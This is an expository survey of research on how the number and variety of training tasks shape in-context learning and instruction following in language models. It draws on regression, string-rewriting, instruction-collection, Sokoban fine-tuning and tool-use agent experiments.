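A model that can solve new tasks may lose that ability if it trains for longer. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, repeated the diversity experiment with regression, with classification, and with guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a few draws. They explain all three sets of results as a trade-off between loss and complexity:

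η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the general predictor's on the training tasks, and ΔC reflects how much more complicated the memorising predictor is. The constants α, γ and a third inside ΔC come from fitting the formula to trained models. If η is positive, the model behaves more like the memorising predictor. Adding tasks makes that predictor more complicated, which favours the general one. More training favours the memorising predictor, because the difference in loss then has more influence.

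The formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs in all three settings. It also implies that the general ability can be temporary. The time before a model lost this ability grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Widening part of the transformer made it memorise more.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós's team on this point. Raventós's team had trained their smaller model four times as long and found that the threshold did not move, but in the urn experiment even models trained on many tasks slowly drifted towards memorising.

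*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Its tasks are Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The experiments give evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the model memorises the chains. Between the two, it learns to predict new chains but later goes back to memorising. Above the second, it seems to keep the ability to predict new chains indefinitely, because it cannot reliably store so many. The evidence for the second threshold is partly an extrapolation from how quickly the temporary phase of generalisation lengthens as chains are added.

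They also traced how the model predicts a new chain. It finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and uses what followed them. Much the same behaviour probably helps a model predict ordinary text with parallel structures, which Chen's team damaged in their experiment.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* derives the timing directly from the data. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, generate documents from D topics, each with its own probabilities for K words. Given an unfamiliar topic, the best prediction for a word that has appeared c times in the first t words is

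(c + 1) / (t + K)

If the vocabulary has four words and one of them has appeared three times in six, the rule gives it a probability of 4/10. A model that has learned the D topics can do better on those topics but worse on new ones. The theory predicts roughly how many training tokens each solution requires:

general rule: K² / 2G

knowledge of the topics: D × K

G is the average reduction in loss from using the general rule instead of guessing. The number of topics does not appear in the first expression, so when there are enough topics, the model learns the general rule first. It begins to specialise once the training tokens outnumber the D × K probabilities that define the topics. For 512 topics and 32 words, that is about 16,000 tokens. Small transformers matched both predictions closely.

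Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model will eventually lose the general rule as the corpus grows, unless something limits the model's size or training. Gibson's upper threshold could be such a limit. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

If natural text behaves similarly, long training on a narrow corpus could weaken in-context learning even in a model trained on nothing else. In a general model trained further on medical abstracts, this effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting.

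### Many rules or many examples of each

Regression experiments test whether a model can work out a task from examples. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, instead gave small GPT-2-style models an explicit instruction to replace one string of letters with another. For instance, a model told to replace "iss" with "art" in "mississippi" should write "martissippi", changing only the first match. This task is closer to a zero-shot prompt, because the model must follow an unfamiliar rule from the instruction alone.

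The training set always had a million examples, so adding rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they saw thousands of examples per rule. The change came at around 400 to 500 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to apply new rules, even when each training rule appeared only a handful of times.

In a harder version, some inputs did not contain the string to be replaced, and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every input unchanged, so they got those cases right without learning to follow the instruction. A test with many such cases would have overstated their ability.

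Variety in the inputs also helped. Zhang and colleagues trained models on strings in which the target appeared either a fixed number of times or a mixture of five different numbers of times. They then tested the models on strings in which it appeared between 1 and 20 times.

| Occurrences in training | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
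| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Models trained on 500 rules reached an accuracy of 0.62 when the inputs were varied, but almost zero when they were uniform. With 200 rules, varying the inputs made no difference. The number of rules a model needs therefore depends on what else varies in the data.

Real corpora contain some tasks far more often than others. To imitate this, the team drew most of the examples from a few rules. Models trained on 1,000 rules then did much worse, probably because many of the rules had become too rare to help. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules did only slightly worse. A rare kind of request in web text may therefore still be useful if the text also contains many other rare kinds.

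The team also tested Llama-2-7B, which had already learned plain replacement in pre-training, on a harder task that involved encrypting the new word. Fine-tuning on more distinct instructions again helped. At 9,000 instructions, discarding half the examples hurt performance only when it was done unevenly.

### Tasks that are numerous but alike

Training on many rules was not enough when they all came from one narrow family. Zhang's team trained models on rules that used only strings of repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", only repeating patterns, such as "abcabc", or only mirrored patterns. The models could apply new rules from the same family but had zero accuracy on less restricted strings. Combining repeated letters with repeating patterns did not help. Combining all three families did, although models trained on 500 rules or fewer still failed.

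The follow-up, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), adds that mixing families works less well when each family is very restricted. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B to apply algebraic identities, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), to longer expressions. With 50,000 examples in every run, training on more identities made the model better at applying new ones.

*Only-IF* reports an experiment in which the model was meant to specialise in certain identities and was tested on more complicated versions of them. The best training mix included some examples of other identities, but too many lowered accuracy. The paper also reports benefits from adding general instructions to real coding data.

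Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from their spread more precisely. They again used regression, but w was a direction in ten-dimensional space. During training, w had to lie within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. A small angle allowed only similar tasks, and an angle of 180 degrees allowed every direction. In the main experiment, each training sequence had a freshly drawn w, so tasks did not repeat.

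Models trained on tasks from a region of less than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside that region and worse on tasks outside it. Models trained on wider regions did about equally well everywhere. With noisier data, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

The result is less impressive than these angles suggest, because in ten dimensions a region of 120 degrees covers about 94% of all directions, and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99%. The models did learn to handle directions far from any in their training, but only after training on most of the possible directions. A region of 90 degrees, which covers half of them, was not enough.

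To see how number and spread interact, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Some models could solve only the tasks they had trained on, some could also solve new tasks from the same region, and some could solve tasks from anywhere. Solving tasks from anywhere required both enough tasks and enough spread. Similarly, a medical corpus with millions of documents might teach a model to handle new material of the same kind but not other requests.

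Narrow training also had an advantage. With only a few examples in the prompt, the specialised models beat ordinary least squares, a general method of fitting a line, on tasks from their own region, because they could use what they had learned about those tasks in training.

Similar results hold for some curved relationships. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the number of training prompts at 1.2 million and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192. This narrowed the gap between new and familiar tasks in both types of model tested, although one type became less accurate on the familiar tasks.

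### Repetition, rare items and changing meanings

A model can also acquire in-context learning without training on separate tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the model to label. Most characters kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or look back through the sequence.

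To test in-context learning, the team used characters the model had never seen and assigned them labels at random, which left it nothing to memorise. Several properties of the training data improved performance on this test:

- Characters appeared in bursts, several times in one sequence instead of evenly across the data.
- The data contained many different characters, each of them rare.
- The same character could have different labels in different sequences.
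- Examples of the same character looked different from one another.

In-context learning required both bursts and a large number of characters. Most changes that improved it also made the model worse at remembering labels from training, and some models lost their in-context ability as training continued.

The team found one way to preserve both abilities, which was to make some characters much more common than others. They set the frequency of the character with rank r in proportion to

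1 / r^α

At α = 0 all characters are equally common, and at α = 1 the most common character appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. With α near 1, the model memorised the common characters but could still use the sequence to label new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same distribution, but Chan and colleagues note that the best value of α may differ under other training conditions.

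The architecture also mattered. Two types of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, never learned to use the context this way, even with the same data and a similar number of parameters.

These properties do not clearly separate narrow text from general text. A court opinion repeats the names of its parties, which may appear in no other document, and a medical abstract may repeat the name of a new drug. Both are narrow in subject but contain bursts of rare words, so they could support some in-context learning while giving a model little training on requests.

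### Facts in few or many templates

A corpus can also present its facts in too few contexts. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built sequences from 100 facts and ten templates. Each fact is a pair of tokens, like a drug and its side effect, and the model must learn that the first goes with the second. The template determines the filler tokens around the pair, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both.

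The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine. Each fact and each template appeared about equally often at every level of diversity, so only the combinations changed. They tested whether the model could complete a sequence that put a known fact into a template where it had never appeared. A correct completion needed the right fact in the right position with suitable filler.

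The damage from low diversity depended on how the templates differed:

| What differs between templates | Filler tokens | Position of the fact | Recall of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler only | Worsens with long training | Little effect | Slight delay |
| Position only | Little effect | Slow or failed | Severe failure |
| Both | Worsens with long training | Slow or failed | Severe failure |

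A model can therefore store a fact but fail to produce it because the surrounding pattern is unfamiliar. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, where presenting a fact in several wordings made it much easier to retrieve. A single score for generalisation can also mislead, since the same lack of variety left some abilities intact and ruined others.

After about 3,000 training steps, models trained on moderately diverse data recalled the most facts. By 16,000 steps, models trained on highly diverse data had made up for their slow start, whereas those trained on data with very low diversity mostly had not improved. The exception was when every template put the fact in the same position. The best level of diversity may therefore be lower for a short training run than for a long one.

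Variety can also speed up early learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on several types of regression together started improving sooner than models trained on each type alone.

The experiment most relevant to domain training started with a model that had already learned from high-diversity data. Behnia and colleagues froze all of it except the output layer, which turns internal features into token probabilities, and retrained that layer on low-diversity data. The model still handled new combinations perfectly. When they let the rest of the model train on the low-diversity data too, performance fell because the narrow data damaged features the model had learned well.

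Retraining only the output layer on varied data barely improved a model that had learned from low-diversity data. The medical and Korean models, by contrast, did well after fine-tuning. But their fine-tuning changed more than the output layer and used examples of the tested task, so it could have taught them what they lacked.

### What carries over to natural text

The best-supported lesson is that more examples of the same few tasks cannot replace new tasks. Experiments on regression and string rewriting both show this while holding the amount of training fixed, which studies of real corpora seldom did. The Korean question-and-answer model fits the pattern, since it could translate but not find answers in a passage. The Korean news model also fits, because it did worse when given labelled headlines, much as the finite-set predictor grows more certain of a wrong answer. That last resemblance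 may be superficial, because nobody has shown that the news model was matching the headlines to a task it had memorised.

It is much harder to say how much variety is enough. Raventós's team point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks. Predicting the next word of a medical abstract could count as one task, or as thousands if each kind of finding and comparison is a separate task. Without a way to count tasks, no one can tell whether a corpus is above or below a threshold.

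The artificial data also leave out the problem that Cheng's team blamed for poor prompting, which is a shortage of input-output patterns in the training text. In the regression experiments, every training sequence is a list of inputs and outputs, and in the string experiments, every example contains an instruction and a response. The models therefore see the test format throughout training, and only the tasks vary. A corpus of court opinions may lack that format altogether. These experiments support the claim that task diversity matters, but they cannot show what happens when text contains few input-output patterns of any kind. *Facts in Stats* comes closest, since it changes the position of facts within a sequence, but its prompts are still the first halves of sequences like those in training.

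Regression may also make generalisation look easier than it is in language. One short procedure, ridge regression, solves every task in the family, so a model that learns it can handle any new w. Translating a sentence, summarising a judgment and finding a dose in a patient's notes share no such procedure. They do share some more basic skills, such as recognising a request and using the text it refers to, but a model might learn those from varied examples without becoming good at each task. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* notes that the evidence is mixed. Many studies of regression report that in-context learning still works when the data change, but one experiment with language found that it generally worked only on data like those in training.

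## What instruction collections add

In the experiments with artificial tasks, researchers could count tasks exactly, but only in invented data. With instruction collections, which are datasets of many tasks written as instructions with responses, they can make similar counts in real language. Because people assemble these collections task by task, researchers can add tasks, wordings and examples separately and measure each effect. But the models in these experiments have already had broad pre-training, so the results show only what variety adds late in training.

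### How a collection is built

Later instruction collections followed the pattern of three from 2021 and 2022. Wei and colleagues made one to train FLAN, their instruction-tuned version of a Google model. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) made another for the model T0, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) made the largest, presented in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and used it to train Tk-Instruct.

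Writing everything from scratch would be expensive, so all three projects relied heavily on existing datasets. In a dataset of duplicate questions, for example, each item is two questions and a label for whether they mean the same thing. People write templates, which are requests with gaps, and a program fills the gaps from each item. The invented item below is a pair of questions with the label "duplicate".

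| Template | Text the model reads | Text it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | "First question: Can metformin lower my B12? Second question: Does metformin cause low vitamin B12? Do these ask the same thing? Options: yes, no" | "yes" |
| Request with a setting | "I run a question site. One post asks 'Can metformin lower my B12?' and another asks 'Does metformin cause low vitamin B12?' Should I merge them?" | "yes" |
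| Reversed | "Write another way of asking 'Can metformin lower my B12?'" | "Does metformin cause low vitamin B12?" |

The second template imitates a T0 template in which a website administrator asks about merging posts. The third swaps input and output, so the model writes a question instead of judging one. A collection with reversed templates therefore gives practice in both writing and judging questions, unlike the paraphrase exercises that Cheng's team mined.

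FLAN has ten templates per dataset, up to three of which reverse the task. For classification tasks, it lists the permitted answers, because a model might otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes". Thirty-six volunteers wrote T0's templates, and the organisers encouraged them to vary their style.

A collection can also include worked examples. If instruct(x) is the request for input x, and y is its response, the few-shot layout in FLAN is

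instruct(x₁) y₁ instruct(x₂) y₂ … instruct(xₖ) yₖ instruct(x)

with at most 16 examples. *Super-NaturalInstructions* gives each task a definition, usually a few sentences long, along with correct and incorrect examples. By default, Tk-Instruct reads the definition and two correct examples before each input.

The last step is to choose held-out tasks. Removing one dataset is not enough if the collection contains others like it, so the FLAN team removed all datasets of the same type and trained a separate model for each type they tested. To test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, they also removed the paraphrase datasets.

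| | FLAN | T0 | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the collection | 62 datasets in 12 clusters | 62 datasets in 12 tasks | 1,616 tasks of 76 types |
| Instructions | 10 templates per dataset | about 8 templates per training dataset | 1 definition per task, with examples |
| Held out | one cluster at a time | 4 tasks | 12 types |
| Largest model (parameters) | 137 billion | 11 billion | 11 billion, for English |

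The word "task" means different things in these collections. T0's 12 tasks are broad, such as summarisation, whereas those in *Super-NaturalInstructions* are much narrower, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. A claim that a model needs several hundred tasks therefore means little outside the collection it refers to.

### More tasks or more examples

Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained models on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Every model trained for 30,000 steps, so the gain did not come from longer training. But adding a cluster also added datasets. In a second experiment, the team used all seven clusters and increased the datasets in each from one to as many as four, which improved performance by almost 10% on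 average. Models evidently benefit from new datasets even in clusters they already train on.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task in separate experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, out of 100. Performance on held-out tasks grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tasks, up to the full 757:

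score ≈ a + b log₂ T

T is the number of tasks, and b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 64 to 128 tasks therefore helps about as much as going from 378 to 756. Returns diminish under this formula, so adding one task to a collection of 100 helps about 7.5 times as much as adding one to a collection of 750.

Adding examples of each task stopped helping at 64, although the average task in the collection has about 3,100. The benefit of adding tasks therefore probably doesn't come from the extra examples they bring. Training on more tasks also let a smaller model nearly match a larger one. T5-large, which has about a quarter as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter model, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the larger model scored 48.4 after training on 128.

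This is some of the best evidence in natural language that variety matters more than amount, and it agrees with the string-rewriting results. But it does not show which aspect of variety matters. The team drew the tasks at random, so a larger sample contained more tasks and probably also more types of task. Goddard's regression experiments did separate the number of tasks from their spread.

T0 provides a weaker test. Webson and colleagues compared versions trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets, and median accuracy rose on all five held-out datasets with each increase. But they did not choose the extra datasets at random. The first ten added came from the tests used for GPT-3 and the next six from SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, so they may have been unusually good preparation for other benchmarks.

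Early studies disagreed about whether instruction tuning helps small models. In the FLAN experiments, it improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. T0, however, improved at 3 billion parameters. The T0 team thought the difference might come from T5's pre-training on filling gaps in text or from their more varied prompts, but tested neither idea. In the *Super-NaturalInstructions* tests, the tuned T5-large easily beat an 11-billion-parameter T5 without instruction tuning, which scored 30.2. Small size alone evidently doesn't prevent a model from benefiting.

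### More wordings of the same task

Base models can be very sensitive to wording. Webson and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether one sentence follows from another, with the request worded ten ways. One wording reached 58.8% accuracy, but the median of the other nine was 52.96%, close to guessing.

"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" compares versions of T0 trained on the same datasets for the same number of steps, varying only the number of prompts. A single prompt per dataset gave a substantial improvement over no instruction tuning. Raising the average to 5.7 increased median accuracy on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made accuracy depend less on the wording of the test prompt on 7 of the 11. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as by reversing it, brought the average to 8.03, which raised the median again on 9 datasets and further reduced the dependence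 on wording on 8.

These counts are suggestive but not conclusive. If extra prompts made no difference, the median would still rise on 8 or more of 11 independent datasets about 11% of the time. Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from using four or ten templates instead of one, and none at all when each cluster contained several datasets. Webson's team suggested that their own prompts added more variety because they were longer and more creative. The experiments also measured different things. FLAN's measured average performance, whereas T0's measured sensitivity to wording as well. In T0, adding datasets raised the median on every test but did not consistently reduce this sensitivity. Training on more tasks may therefore make a model better at new tasks in general, while training on more wordings may make it less dependent on how someone phrases a request.

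Another FLAN experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of instructions by comparing three models trained on the same datasets. The first was trained with natural instructions, the second with only the dataset's name before each input, and the third with no indication of the task. All three were then tested with natural instructions on four held-out task clusters.

| What came before the response in training | Average score |
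|---|---|
| Input only | 37.3 |
| Dataset name and input | 46.6 |
| Natural instruction with the input | 55.2 |

All three models were trained on the same tasks, so training on the right outputs was not enough. Some of the first model's disadvantage must come from ambiguity, because its input did not always show whether to translate a sentence or do something else with it. Dataset names removed that ambiguity and closed about half the gap. The second model's score hardly changed (47.0) when it was tested with dataset names instead of instructions, perhaps because the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives little information about the task.

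The FLAN experiments support the idea that a model benefits from training on text in which a response follows a request. Their base model had trained on web pages, Wikipedia and dialogue, yet when asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It also scored near zero with FLAN's prompts on most tasks that required it to write text. Even broad pre-training that includes dialogue can therefore leave a model poor at following direct requests.

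Instructions can also lower scores. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference that are already written as unfinished text. T0's median on HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them. When a test amounts to continuing a passage, the passage already conveys most of what an instruction would add.

### Definitions and worked examples

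Prompts also differ in whether they describe a task or demonstrate it. Wang and colleagues trained models on the same tasks in several prompt formats and tested each model on every format. This separates the effect of format from the effect of task far more cleanly than comparing corpora can.

| Layout in training | Tested on definition only | Tested on two examples only | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
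| Short task label | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained on worked examples did well when the prompt contained some, but it scored only 22.4 when it had to follow a definition alone, lower than the model trained only on short labels. Learning from examples and following a description are therefore partly separate skills, and training on one can leave the other weak. A model trained on medical abstracts could stay good at using worked examples while getting worse at following descriptions.

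Training on both layouts gave nearly the best result in every column. When tested on definitions alone, it scored about three points lower than training on definitions only. Extra material did not always help. Using four examples instead of two lowered the combined layout's score from 54.3 to 53.5. Adding incorrect examples instead left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations of the examples as well lowered it to 52.6.

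FLAN's few-shot results are also consistent with a benefit from combining instructions with worked examples. Adding examples to the prompt improved average performance in every task cluster and made performance less sensitive to the choice of template. In French-to-English translation, the average rose from 35.5 to 38.0 BLEU, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 1.3 to 0.1.

A model trained on varied instructions in one style may still do poorly on instructions in another. T0 learned from hundreds of short prompts. It scored 32.3 on the tests in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where task definitions average 57 words, compared with 30.2 for T5 without instruction tuning and 28.5 for copying the output of a worked example. Tk-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters as T0, scored 62.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference in prompting style held T0 back, but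 the collections also contain different tasks, so style may not be the whole reason.

### Training on a prompt that never changes

Fine-tuning on a single prompt can still damage instruction following in more recent models. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied this using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. They used two games, one of which was Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompt always named the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts renamed them as letters, numbers or arbitrary symbols.

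After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none with renamed moves. It could still plan a route. In one test, the prompt specified numeric answers, but the game accepted only the original words. The model succeeded 93% of the time because it kept writing the words it had learned instead of numbers.

The training loss explains why this can happen. Let s be the state of the puzzle, i the instruction and y the correct move. If i is the same in every example, then on the training data

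p(y | s, i) = p(y | s)

A model that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that uses it. Lin's team found that the models followed new instructions at first but stopped as training continued. Every training example contained a request and a response, so the problem was not a shortage of input-output patterns.

For a second version of the training data, the team drew four random words for each example and told the model which move each one meant. They also trained models on responses with written reasoning before the move. The table gives the share of puzzles Qwen2.5-7B solved.

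| Training data | Original | Moves as letters | Moves as numbers | Moves as symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Fixed names, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Varied names, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Varying the names almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so new subject matter cannot explain the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues report the version of each model that did best on average across the tests.

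The second game was an arithmetic puzzle with playing cards, in which the prompt sets the values of the jack, queen and king. When training always set them to 10, Llama solved no puzzles in which they were worth 5. Training with several values raised its success rate on those puzzles to 64%. But when the cards were worth 12, higher than any number in the original training puzzles, it solved only 10%. Adding written reasoning raised this to 90%. Training on varied instructions can teach a model to take the instruction into account, but the model may still be unable to do what the instruction requires.

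A narrow corpus could cause a similar problem even if it is full of questions and answers. If every question in a medical FAQ calls for the same kind of short explanation, a model can predict the answers without paying much attention to what kind of response each question requests.

### More kinds of tools or four times the data

Many current models act as agents, calling tools such as search engines and databases to complete a task. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models benefit more from more varied data or from more data. They assembled 373 working tools for finance, medicine, biology, academic research and general use. To create each task, they gave a language model a subject and 15 to 50 of the tools. The model called some of them, then wrote a question that the results could answer. It repeated this three times, making the question harder as it gathered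 more evidence. Because the model based each question on real results, every task has a solution.

A stronger model then solved the tasks, and the team trained Qwen3-8B on its successful attempts. For comparison, they trained the same model on web-research tasks that used only search and browsing. The figures below are averages of the ten scores they report from nine benchmarks. None of the training tasks came from these benchmarks.

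| Tools in the training data | 12,000 solved tasks | 48,000 solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing (2 tools) | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Finance and general tools (174) | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| All domains (373) | 29.9 | 31.8 |

The model trained on 12,000 tasks with all the tools beat the one trained on 48,000 tasks with two tools by more than seven points. Training on 12,000 tasks from medicine, biology or academic research alone gave similar results, so finance does not seem to have been an unusually poor starting point. More data improved the finance model by about five points, but the larger dataset also contained many new combinations of tools.

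Narrow training also did some harm. On MedAgentBench, where a model works with a simulated system of patient records, Qwen3-8B scored 38.4 before training, 29.7 after training on 48,000 web-research tasks, and 47.6 after training instead on 12,000 tasks from all domains. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, it scored 10.8 before training, 4.2 after the web-research tasks, and 12.5 after the tasks from all domains. The training data consisted of tasks with solutions in all cases, so these losses resemble the effect of a fixed prompt more than that of too few requests.

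The comparison with "four times more data" needs care because every run used the same 19,200 sequences' worth of training (300 steps of 64 sequences). Unless each sequence contained several solutions, the models with 48,000 tasks trained on fewer than half of them. The larger datasets then offered more distinct examples but no more training, and a longer run might have gained more from them. The extra domains also brought some training data closer to the tests, since two benchmarks concern finance and one concerns medicine. This similarity can't easily explain all the gains, because adding medical tools to the finance data also raised the score on GAIA, a test of general web research, from 32.0 to 45.5.

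### Counting variety in tool use

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure the variety of their data directly. They divided tools into those that retrieve information and those that process it, and drew each solution as a graph of calls, with links where one call depends on another. They then sorted the graphs by the kinds of tool involved and by shape. There are three possibilities for the kinds of tool: retrieval only, processing only, or both. There are 74 possibilities for shape: one for a single call, five for unconnected calls, four for chains of different lengths, and 16 for each of four more complicated structures. The total number of classes is

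3 × (1 + 5 + 4 + 4 × 16) = 222

Two solutions can therefore count as similar even if one is about a drug and the other about a share price. This helps separate the form of a task from its subject, which the diversity coefficient for raw text does not clearly do.

| Measure, for 48,000 solved tasks each | Search and browsing | All domains |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets of available tools | 1 | 46,398 |
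| Different sequences of calls | 1,231 | 25,084 |
| Different graphs | 19,442 | 39,810 |
| Classes of graph, out of 222 | 65 | 153 |
| Average calls per task | 15.2 | 11.1 |

The more varied dataset led to better results, but two datasets are too few to show how well any of these measures predicts performance. The number of available toolsets seems to be a poor predictor. It grew by similar amounts whether the team added more finance tasks or new domains, yet the model trained on new domains ended almost five points higher. New kinds of tool apparently mattered more than new combinations of familiar ones. The average number of calls is no better a predictor, since the narrow tasks required more calls.

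The tasks became harder as they became more varied. As the task-writing cycle went from one round to three, the number of graph classes in a sample of 4,000 tasks rose from 42 to 165, and the share of tasks a strong model could solve fell from 66.8% to 41.2%. The team did not train separate models on tasks from each round. A fair test of the measure would compare datasets with different numbers of graph classes but the same tools and similar difficulty.

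### When a closer match matters more

Variety helps most with tasks that the training data does not cover. When the target task is known in advance, training on examples of it is often better. Wang and colleagues estimated an upper limit for their English tests by training a model on up to 1,000 examples of each test task. It scored 74.3, compared with 62.0 for Tk-Instruct, which was trained on 757 other tasks.

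The tool experiments give a more direct comparison because the amount of data is the same. With 12,000 training tasks each, the model trained only on search and browsing beat the finance model on all four tests of general web research, although the finance data covered 174 tools. On Xbench-DeepSearch, the search model scored 50.1 and the finance model scored 31.2. Even a model trained on all 373 tools only matched the search model on that test.

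Other specialists also did well on their own kind of task. SWE-Dev-8B, which started from the same Qwen model and trained on software problems, scored 19.5 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the final DIVE model's 18.3. But SWE-Dev-8B scored 14.2 on MedAgentBench, far below the 38.4 of the model it started from. WebExplorer-8B, a web-research specialist, beat the DIVE model on all four general web tests when the DIVE model had learned only from solved examples. The DIVE model overtook it after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for correct answers.

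Variety can also lower accuracy on the original task, though the drop is not large and does not always occur. In Sokoban, varying the names of the moves lowered Qwen's success on ordinary puzzles from 98% to 91%, and on the larger grid with two boxes from 19% to 9%. Llama's success on ordinary puzzles fell by only one point, and both models improved on the original task in the card game.

Varied wording did little for harder problems, but written reasoning helped with most of them. The comparison does not show how much of that benefit came from the reasoning itself. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each training problem from another model and kept all the correct ones, so the reasoning data could contain several examples per problem, while the other data had only one.

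## Pre-training on documents rewritten as instructions

Most instruction collections contain different text from a model's pre-training documents, so training on them changes content as well as format. Rewriting one set of documents as requests and responses and pre-training on the result tests the format explanation more directly, because the subject matter stays roughly fixed. Cheng's team tried a simple version by mining exercises with regular expressions. Later projects use language models to do the rewriting, which allows many more kinds of task.

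### A model that writes exercises

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B into an "instruction synthesiser", a model that reads a document and writes tasks about it, with answers. The training data came from more than 30 existing datasets, mostly for reading comprehension, in which each passage comes with several questions and answers. They used at most 10,000 passages from each dataset.

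Each training sequence held several passages from the same dataset, so the synthesiser learned to keep to a pattern. If the earlier passages came with true-or-false questions, it would write true-or-false questions for the next one. The team used this habit to build few-shot examples. The synthesiser reads a document T₁ and writes a set of pairs P₁. It then reads T₁, P₁ and a new document T₂, and writes P₂ in a similar style. The text for pre-training is the whole chain:

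T₁ P₁ T₂ P₂ … T_M P_M

Each original document stays in the text, followed by about five pairs of roughly 52 tokens each, and the model trains on every token.

For training from scratch, the team used about 100 billion tokens of web text and added exercises to a fifth of the documents. With the same total number of training tokens, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 46.6 for a 500-million-parameter model and from 48.6 to 49.7 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The gains are small, but the exercises amounted to only about 10 billion tokens. Mixing the synthesiser's own training data into the raw text instead gave an average of 44.4, so those datasets alone don't explain the improvement.

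The team also trained Llama3-8B further on PubMed abstracts or financial news, this time adding exercises to every document. All the mixtures included general instructions.

| Further training | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions alone | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| With raw text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| With text and regex-mined exercises | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| With text and synthesised exercises, unchained | 58.5 | 73.1 |
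| With text and synthesised exercises, chained | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Only the chained exercises clearly beat general instructions alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute the mined exercises' weak result to their limited diversity. Limited diversity can't be the whole reason, because the unchained exercises came from the same synthesiser as the chained ones and did no better than the mined ones. Seven of the ten tests used prompts with worked examples, so the chains probably helped by giving the model practice with that format.

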